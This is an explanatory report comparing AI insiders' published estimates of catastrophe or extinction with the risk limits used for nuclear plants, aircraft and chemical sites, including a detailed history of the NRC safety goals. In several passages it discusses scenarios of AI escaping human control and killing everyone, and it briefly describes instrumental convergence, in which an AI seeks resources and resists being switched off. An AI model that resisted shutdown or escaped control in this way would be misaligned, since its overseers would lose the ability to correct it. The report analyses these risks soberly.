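# AI insiders' estimates of catastrophe compared with the risk limits of other industries

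## What is being compared, and why

Some leaders and employees of the companies building the most advanced AI put the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe at 10% or more, and some of them define catastrophe as the death of everyone. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical sites use limits several orders of magnitude lower, often near one in a million per year. Critics compare the two figures and conclude that AI companies are taking a risk that no other industry could take. Researchers had been making this comparison for some time before the general public took it up in September 2026.

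On September 8 of that year, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His concern was with future systems. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he called the risk from existing models low but was worried about rapid advances and self-improvement. GDN Online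 noted that he did not explain how the extinction would happen.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, far more than earlier warnings of the same kind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He attributes the difference partly to public anger over data centers, which had hardened during 2026, and partly to what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim becomes more plausible to people because they keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no evidence for the 10% estimate. The idea was not new to voters either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that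 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled in late May and early June thought human extinction from AI likely, while only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

Many readers know the comparison from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The article remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It then describes a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers, before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. The warning is about future aircraft rather than the plane about to take off, which fits what Hubinger had said about current and future models.

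Some people believed the researchers were sincere and were furious. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused them of announcing that they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, with no interest in stopping. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but his accusation is about what the researchers believe, so it would stand even if they were wrong. Others doubted that the researchers meant what they said. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, suggested that some of the messaging could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market debuts.

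### The comparison in its simplest form

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the leading textbook on AI, had made this comparison earlier in 2026 at a conference in Munich. Koch reports in *Germansplaining*, a newspaper column, that Russell said people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown. He suggested that they might accept something like a one-in-100-million risk of extinction caused by AI. He said some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in 10.

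Dividing an estimate by a risk limit gives the gap between them. An estimate of one in 10 is 100,000 times a limit of one in a million and 10 million times a limit of one in 100 million, so the choice of limit changes the gap a hundredfold. Russell gave the larger factor, but the limit he used is his own suggestion, not a regulator's rule.

A more basic problem with both quotients is that they compare different kinds of figures. The meltdown figure is the level of risk that society accepts, per year, for an accident at a reactor. The executives' figure is an opinion about what will happen to everybody alive and, as Koch reports it, covers no stated period. Each of these differences needs to be resolved before a ratio between the numbers means much.

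### Risk has two parts

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Risk* defines risk as the combined answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, also from the commission, gives the example of driving to the store. The trip is considered a small risk because accidents are rare and usually cause only slight injuries.

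Safety engineers often multiply the two parts together. A 1 in 100 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a hundred both come to 0.01 expected deaths. This doesn't mean the public should regard the two risks as equal. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis, separated the risk to an individual from the risk to society because people weigh them differently.

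For AI, the trouble begins with the consequence. People call their estimate a "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and they do not agree on what doom is. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The wording of individual statements varies just as much:

- Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans.
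- Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".
- Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", in words that Chivers (2026) quotes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. If that happened, Christiano wrote, most people could die.

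Catastrophe includes extinction as well as disasters that leave most people alive, so nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe. Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" might therefore come from people with the same expectations, one of whom was asked about a wider range of disasters.

Lawmakers use the word "catastrophic" for even smaller events. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), recent statutes in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, 160 million times the statutes' threshold of 50. A person's estimate of "AI catastrophe" can therefore depend on the definition, since they may think an event at the low end of this range likely and extinction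 nearly impossible. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but thinks the odds of AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, are well worth debating.

### A chance per year and a chance in total

Suppose a house has a 1 in 300 chance of a serious fire each year (a figure invented for easy arithmetic), and its owner wants to know the chance of at least one such fire during a 30-year mortgage. The chance of no serious fire in one year is 299/300, so the chance of none in thirty years is 299/300 to the 30th power, or about 0.905. The chance of at least one is therefore about 9.5%.

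So "1 in 300" and "nearly 1 in 10" can describe the same house. The first is an annual rate and the second a total. In general, if the annual rate is *p* and the period is *n* years, the total is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and when *p* is very small this is close to *n* times *p*. A rate of one in a million per year adds up to about 30 in a million over the life of the mortgage, or 1 in 33,000.

Industrial risk limits are nearly always rates, such as the risk per year of running a plant or per hour of flight. Estimates of AI catastrophe nearly always give a total probability instead. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, so it is easy to convert to a yearly rate. Amodei's 25%, as Axios quotes it, has no end date, so readers must assume one to convert it.

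The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year. This may be roughly right for house fires, but many of the people who give estimates for AI expect the danger to rise with the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can do, and of the superintelligence that might follow it. If they are right, a ten-year average understates the risk in the worst year and overstates it in the safer years.

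### A limit and an estimate

A limit is a decision about how much risk to accept. It can be too strict or too lax, but evidence can't show it to be wrong the way it can with an estimate, which is a belief about how much risk there is.

In the older industries both exist, and the safety case for a plant consists largely in showing that the estimate falls below the limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the British nuclear scheme, in which a yearly risk of death below one in a million is "broadly acceptable" and one above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable". (The much-quoted one in a million is therefore the comfortable end of the scale, a hundred times below the level that the regulator rules out.)

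AI companies mostly have no limit of this sort. Ziosi and colleagues find that the companies rely instead on capability thresholds, which require a developer to add specified safeguards once a model can do some specified thing. These thresholds do not set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. The popular comparison is therefore between an estimate of AI risk and a limit from another industry. This is legitimate, but it differs from comparing the chance of an AI catastrophe with the chance of a meltdown at an actual reactor, which could be well below what the rules permit.

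### A degree of belief and a counted frequency

An insurer can find the chance of a house fire by counting fires in many similar houses, but nobody can count human extinctions this way. When Hubinger writes "I personally think", the number that follows is a credence, a measure of how strongly he believes something. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon, as reproduced in the IADC Lexicon, defines this kind of "subjective probability" as a personal judgment or degree of belief about how likely an event is, given the available evidence.

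Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in founding modern AI and has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling." Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. One person might say 10% because they see a 1 in 5 chance that the pessimists' theory is right, and a 1 in 2 chance of extinction if it is. Another might have no theory and choose 10% because 1% sounds complacent and 50% hysterical.

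Industrial risk figures also rest partly on judgment, so they differ less from AI insiders' estimates than they seem to. Engineers cannot observe a reactor for a million years, so they calculate such small probabilities from the failure rates of pumps and valves and from judgments about what operators will do. Some of those judgments are credences too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that subjective probabilities may help to capture the uncertainty when experts cannot agree on how likely a harm is. The main difference is that reactor estimates draw on a good deal of recorded experience, at least with the reactor's parts, whereas no such experience exists for superintelligence.

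### Whose estimates count

The argument relies on the estimates coming from insiders. Here, an insider is someone who leads, works at or recently left a company building the most advanced AI, or a researcher who helped to found the field. Amodei, Hubinger, Coxon and Hinton each qualify under a different part of that definition. Insiders are not all pessimists. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

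Insiders at the companies are worth listening to because they see models that the public has not seen, but they may also have a financial motive for what they say. Coxon responded to this concern in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That rules out one motive for him, but not for colleagues who stayed. Lambert worries instead that people inside these companies, however sincere, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their sense of what comes next. He grants that they have forecast AI's progress better than he would have done. But their success at predicting what AI can do is only indirect evidence that they can predict whether it will kill anyone.

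The remaining questions are how large the gap is between insiders' estimates and other industries' limits when both refer to the same harm over the same period, and what that gap implies. It may or may not show that AI companies really are playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, or that no other industry would accept such a risk. Judging either claim depends on whether a researcher's degree of belief can be compared with a regulator's limit at all.

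## What AI company leaders and researchers have estimated

Most of the well-known estimates began as brief remarks, such as a post on X, an answer on a podcast or a reply to a senator. Few speakers defined the event they meant, and fewer still said what period their estimate covered. The table below uses their own words where possible.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post and the opening of Coxon's. For most other people, the fullest records are two collections of quotations. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, compiled one. The other, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, is an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

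| Person and role | Date | Number | Event | Period and any condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead, Anthropic | Sept. 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills "all humans" | Next decade |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | Oct. 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
| Amodei | Sept. 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
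| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Feb. 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" | None given |
| Musk | March 2025 | 10–20% | "Killer robots annihilating humanity" (the questioner's words) | 5 to 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 2024 | Above 50% | "The existential threat" | None given; his own view before allowing for other people's |
| Hinton | By Aug. 2025 | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years; what he would tell governments |
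| Hinton | Sept. 2026 | 10% | Human extinction | He called the figure "not unreasonable" |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award laureate | 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Paul Christiano, former alignment head at OpenAI, now on its board | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labor obsolete |
| Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" | Same period |
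| Christiano | Sept. 2026 | None | Permanent loss of control | If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, later at Anthropic | 2023 | 10–90% | "p(doom)", undefined | None given |
| Victoria Krakovna, researcher, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder, DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
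| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom" | None given |
| Jacob Hilton, Alignment Research Center | Undated | 1–10% | Human extinction | By 2100 |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | Sept. 2026 | None | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade |
| Yann LeCun, Turing Award laureate | Reported 2026 | None | AI doom, which he thinks much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | None given |

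Both collections come from people who want readers to take the danger seriously and who chose quotations accordingly. ControlAI quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos warning in December 2023 that even specialized AI "could be very bad for humanity", but leaves out his statement that same month that AI tools were much more likely to help and save people than to destroy them. Such lists are useful for checking what a person said but are poor evidence of what insiders in general believe.

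### Estimates of extinction

Hubinger's statement is one of the clearest in the table because it specifies both who dies and by when. But ">10%" is only a lower bound, so it is consistent with thinking extinction is 11% likely or 60% likely.

The figure is also mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. In a follow-up post quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger, who considers present models low-risk, said he worries about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which is then better at building the next one. Anthropic's own assessment is compatible with this. According to Maxwell, the company judged in its August safety report that the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing research on its own was low, though it was less confident than before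 and saw "early signs of potential acceleration".

If nearly all of the danger comes from superintelligence, Hubinger's estimate is roughly the product of two others: the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade, and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. He has not published these two estimates. If he thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, an overall estimate of 10% would imply a 20% chance of extinction if it arrived. If he thought its arrival was nearly certain, the implied chance of extinction if it arrived would be close to 10%. People who agree on the overall estimate may therefore disagree widely about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

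Musk has given a similar figure at least twice, as quoted by ControlAI. In February 2025 he put a good outcome at 80% and "annihilation" at 20%. A month later Senator Ted Cruz asked him how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%" and gave a period of 5 to 10 years. He halved the estimate as he gave it, which suggests he did not hold it firmly. In February 2026 he said it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. If he still thinks a good outcome is 80% likely, he must expect humanity to do well in most of the futures where it is no longer in charge. Christiano is much less hopeful about such futures.

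Hinton's estimates have varied. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is less. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. Chivers reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

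Hinton may not have changed his mind between these remarks. The higher number is his own reading of the evidence, and the lower ones may be adjusted to account for colleagues who disagree. That adjustment is sensible, but it means his 10% partly reflects other people's estimates, so listing it beside theirs as independent support counts some opinions twice.

### Estimates of wider disasters

Amodei gave his 25% estimate at an Axios event in September 2025, after the interviewer asked for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) records that he first said "I really hate that term" and later gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for middling outcomes. He was probably dividing the possibilities roughly into good and bad, without defining either.

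His October 2023 statement is better on this point, since it refers to a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, which could leave billions of people alive. He put its probability at "somewhere between 10 per cent and 25 per cent", so the later figure matches the top of the earlier range. He may have become more worried, or he may have just stopped giving the range.

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival, whenever that is, of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly ruined its future in that time. At least 26 of those 46 percentage points must therefore come from futures in which most people survive, perhaps under the control of machines or a permanent dictatorship. Most people don't distinguish between these outcomes, so a journalist could honestly report either 20% or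 46% as Christiano's p(doom).

He gave no probability in his warnings of September 2026. He wrote that unless alignment methods improve before superintelligence arrives, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". "I expect" suggests a probability above one half if the methods don't improve in time, but he did not say how likely they are to improve. He also warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. This carries some weight because, according to Chivers, he had long believed that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe.

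An interviewer asked Krakovna for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100, and she answered 20%, "off the top of my head", as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*. Her estimate includes her death whether AI killed everyone or only some people, for instance in an engineered pandemic. Of the estimates in the table, hers is closest to what safety regulators call individual risk, the chance that an activity kills one particular person, although regulators state it per year and her answer covers 77 years.

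Others gave less precise answers. Leike accepted his interviewer's suggested range of more than 10% and less than 90%. Legg said in 2011 that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Bengio said in 2023 that he had been asking people for weeks to convince him there was no need to worry, and that he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent".

The highest estimates come mostly from people outside the companies, including some who used to work at them. Kokotajlo said in 2023 that doom was 70% likely and that anyone who put it below about 20% was being very unreasonable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave a figure of more than 80% the same year and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. He may have had good reasons for the change, but an estimate that quadruples in two years is not a stable measurement of the risk.

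Yudkowsky and Soares also object to all such figures, even though the figures help their case. They argue that a single probability hides what a person assumes about society's response. Two researchers may both say 80%, one because she thinks nobody can prevent the catastrophe and the other because he thinks governments could but won't try. Anyone who mistakes the second view for the first may conclude that trying to prevent the catastrophe is pointless.

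### Leaders and employees who have given no number

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, does not seem to have given a p(doom), though people sometimes attribute one of 10% to him. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, he said that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Neither Axios nor ControlAI, which quotes him at greater length, reports a number from him. He was optimistic because he thought all of humanity would unite to reduce the danger if it became great enough. So he was distinguishing the risk before anyone responds from the risk after they do, a distinction that Yudkowsky and Soares say a single number hides.

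Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made both alarming and reassuring remarks about AI. In 2015 he said, apparently as a joke, that AI would "most likely, lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". That November he told an interviewer he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. Asked in October 2025 whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to the existence of mankind, he said yes. None of these remarks includes a probability, and even the greatest threat to humanity could have a low one.

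Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that claiming there was nothing to worry about seemed "insane" to him. He and Altman both signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it shows that a person took the risk seriously, but someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed as readily as someone who put it at 50%. ControlAI's list has no number for Hassabis either.

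Coxon also belongs in this group, although headlines have attributed a number to him. His resignation post describes his colleagues' beliefs and says "could" without giving a probability. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports that he told CNN that AI as it stands is not a threat to civilization, but that the speed of its improvement frightens him. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports his warning that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. That prediction is separate from the one about dying by 2030 and could come true without it.

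Others have described what insiders believe. Axios quotes Samuel Marks as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who now funds work on AI risk, said in 2023 that he had not met anyone in the AI labs who put the risk below 1%. Russell said in 2024 that the companies thought there was "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction. These accounts are consistent, and Marks and Coxon were in a position to know what their colleagues said. But each account depends on whom the speaker talked to, and none gives a count of how many insiders hold these views.

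### How a number changes when people repeat it

Amodei put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", and news outlets interpreted this in different ways. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", which made his answer look like an estimate of extinction. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks in its headline, but described it as the chance of "AI dooming us all" in its closing paragraphs. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a range of scenarios, from badly misused AI to threats to human existence. A year later, Axios listed his figure next to Hinton's estimate of extinction, as though they had answered the same question.

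If Amodei divided his bad futures in the proportions Christiano used in 2023, with 20 points of mass death for every 46 of ruin, his 25% would include a chance of about 11% that most people die. Amodei has not said that he divides them this way, and the share in which most people die might be much larger or smaller. Anyone who calls his 25% an extinction estimate is assuming that this share is 100%.

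The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon, dropped the "more than", and replaced Hubinger's decade with Coxon's deadline. The shorter period more than doubles the average annual risk, because it fits the same total risk into less than half the time. The summary below the headline gives the correct attribution and period. Maxwell made the estimate less alarming by adding that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post. This turned the estimate into a warning about what happens if nobody acts, whereas Hubinger was giving the risk he expects after accounting for whatever people do to prevent it.

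Hinton's "more than 50%" usually appears without the rest of his sentence. *If Anyone Builds It* cuts the quotation before he explains that he avoids giving this figure because others put the risk lower. Bensinger and colleagues also omit the explanation, but they print his 10% estimate just before the higher one, so readers can see that he has given both. Hinton has exaggerated Yudkowsky's view, saying in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their website that so many nines would be an "insane degree of confidence".

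### Insiders who think the risk is low

Lists of p(doom) figures skew high partly because people who consider the idea silly seldom supply one. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years, is the best-known example. He objects to the reasoning more than to any particular percentage. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals competing for survival and status, and engineers need not build it into a machine.

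Several heads of large technology companies have been dismissive too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence showing up. Later that year, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. These statements are old for such a fast-moving field. In 2024 Zuckerberg limited his reassurance to what anyone would be working on in the following year, leaving the longer term open. All three men had an obvious commercial reason to play down the danger, and Anthropic's critics suspect its staff of having a commercial reason to play it up.

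Some alignment researchers also give low estimates. AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence* gives his probability of extinction by 2100 as 1–10%. Hilton thinks there is a strong case that AI will become very powerful, but he puts less weight on specific stories of how it would go wrong. The top of his range is about the bottom of Hubinger's, and his estimate covers a much longer period.

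The skeptics dispute different parts of Hubinger's two-part estimate. Newport doubts that the present route will lead to superintelligence. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary computer program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out, and he considers the models too uneven in their abilities for such a loop to become superintelligent on its own. He still expects serious harm from agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave to run unsupervised. LeCun and Zador's argument concerns what a superintelligence would do once it existed. Either objection, if correct, would bring the product of the two parts close to zero, even if the other were refuted.

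### Surveys of researchers

The individual quotations were hand-picked, a weakness that surveys avoid. However, most survey respondents are researchers who publish at academic AI conferences rather than insiders, and many work on problems unrelated to superintelligence.

*If Anyone Builds It* reports that in a 2022 survey of 738 researchers from two of the main AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". A slight majority put the chance below 10%. The quoted wording also includes disasters short of extinction.

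AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a larger survey in late 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, and different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction:

- One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%.
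- Another asked for the probability of the same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%.
- A third repeated the first version with a limit of 100 years. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%, because a minority of very high answers pulled it up.

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI by any cause. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of those causes and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the change in wording was enough to double the median. Mentioning a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. Respondents also tend to answer in round numbers, and for most people the next round number after 5% is 10%.

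Critics object that only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and that people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by paying participants and revealing little about the questions in advance. These steps help, but they don't show what the other 85% believe. If most of them thought extinction practically impossible, the median for the whole field would be near zero.

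Using the survey's 5% instead of Hubinger's 10% makes little difference to the comparison with other industries, because it only halves a gap that Russell put at a factor of millions. The survey answers are also three years old and predate the advances that alarmed Hubinger and Coxon.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a smaller survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field from 2025, found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and resist being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they may not have read about the danger because they already found it implausible.

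## The limits set for nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical sites

Each of these industries limits a different event. The best-known American figure for reactors covers damage to the fuel, the one for airliners covers a single type of malfunction, and the one for chemical plants covers the death of a nearby resident. The figures also use different units, and several are goals that companies are not legally required to meet. Anyone dividing an insider's estimate by one of these figures needs to know which event it covers and which unit it uses.

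### The American nuclear safety goals

For the first two decades of nuclear power, American regulators had no overall figure for acceptable risk. They imagined particular accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each one and required equipment that could cope with it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in August 2025, explains that nobody had a method for calculating the risk of an ordinary commercial reactor until 1975, and that regulators had never directly addressed the question "how safe is safe enough?" After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. The NRC did so in a policy statement in August 1986, which was still unchanged when the history was published.

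The statement sets two goals in ordinary words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. Their risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to the other risks that society bears. The NRC uses two numerical objectives to judge whether plants meet these goals:

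- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Engineers who assess new designs use limits of 1 in 2 million per plant-year for the risk of prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer. These figures come from the commission's decision to let nuclear power add 0.1% to the risks Americans already faced, which were about 1 in 2,000 per year for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer. The choice of 0.1% was a judgment, and many in the industry thought 1% more appropriate. The commission considered 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have "no special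 concern", and it added that a risk above this level would not necessarily be significant.

Both objectives limit the risk to each individual, so a plant beside a city can meet them as easily as a plant beside a village, even though an accident near the city would kill far more people. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, pointed this out about the cancer objective in 1985. In its own 1980 draft, the committee had also proposed limits on total deaths. It suggested that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, and ideally fewer than two, for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated, which is roughly a year's output from a large reactor. Pollution from a coal plant generating the same amount would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. The committee also wanted to give large accidents more weight by raising the number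 of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that one accident killing 100 people would count as much as about 250 separate deaths. The NRC kept the comparison with other sources of electricity but adopted neither the weighting nor a limit on total deaths.

The goals also excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. In 1983 the commission said it had no basis for measuring those risks, although it intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low. An estimate of AI catastrophe that includes deliberate misuse therefore covers a kind of risk that the nuclear figures leave out.

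The goals are also not law. NRC staff wrote in 2000 that the policy statement "was not a regulation", though it had influenced several. An operator shows that its plant is safe enough by complying with the commission's detailed rules on design, testing and operation, and the commission uses the goals to judge whether those rules are strict enough for plants in general. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as unusual. In most industries that use risk limits, a company compares its own estimate with the limit before a major decision and adds safety measures if the estimate is too high.

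### Core damage and large releases

Engineers most often quote core damage frequency, which is how often they expect a reactor's fuel to overheat and suffer serious damage. The American benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A country with 100 reactors at that benchmark could expect about one such accident per century.

The NRC included this number in a 1982 draft and a 1983 trial version of its policy statement, but left it out of the final text in 1986. In 1990 the commissioners brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" but told staff not to impose it as a requirement. Staff recommended adding it to the policy in 2000, and the commission at first agreed, but in 2001 it declined to issue the revised statement.

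The choice of 1 in 10,000 depended partly on what engineers could demonstrate. In 1980 the advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that a core would melt much less often than that, because of earthquakes, sabotage and failures of several systems at once. It therefore asked for a separate limit on what happens after the fuel melts. A core can melt inside the thick containment building around the reactor without releasing much radiation, as happened at Three Mile Island. The committee later suggested that at most one core melt in 10 should lead to a large release.

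Large early release frequency measures how often a large amount of radiation is expected to escape before people living nearby have had time to leave. In 1997, NRC staff set its benchmark at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year by working backward from the objective for prompt deaths. That objective requires an average neighbor's risk to stay below 1 in 2 million per year. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, the neighbor's chance of dying in such a release can therefore be as high as 1 in 20. Staff judged from existing risk assessments that a plant at this benchmark would meet the objective.

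A plant that exceeds either benchmark does not have to close. But if its operator requests a license change based on a risk calculation, the change should, under the guidance, reduce the risk or leave it the same. *Risk Metrics*, which White wrote for an alliance that promotes advanced reactors, argues that the benchmarks are so conservative that a plant could exceed them and still meet the health objectives.

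The American benchmark for core damage is a hundred times looser than the one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown that Russell says people accept. The one-in-a-million figure has a long history in the industry, but mostly for events worse than a meltdown. In 1973, staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC existed, proposed one in a million per reactor-year for accidents that would expose people outside the plant to more than a specified dose. Three years later, the advisory committee proposed the same frequency for an accident as serious as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The 1986 policy statement offered it as a guideline for "a large release of radioactive materials".

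NRC staff spent several years trying to define that large release. They gave up in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve. This is a useful precedent for arguments about p(doom), because specialists with decades of research behind them had chosen a probability without first defining the event it referred to.

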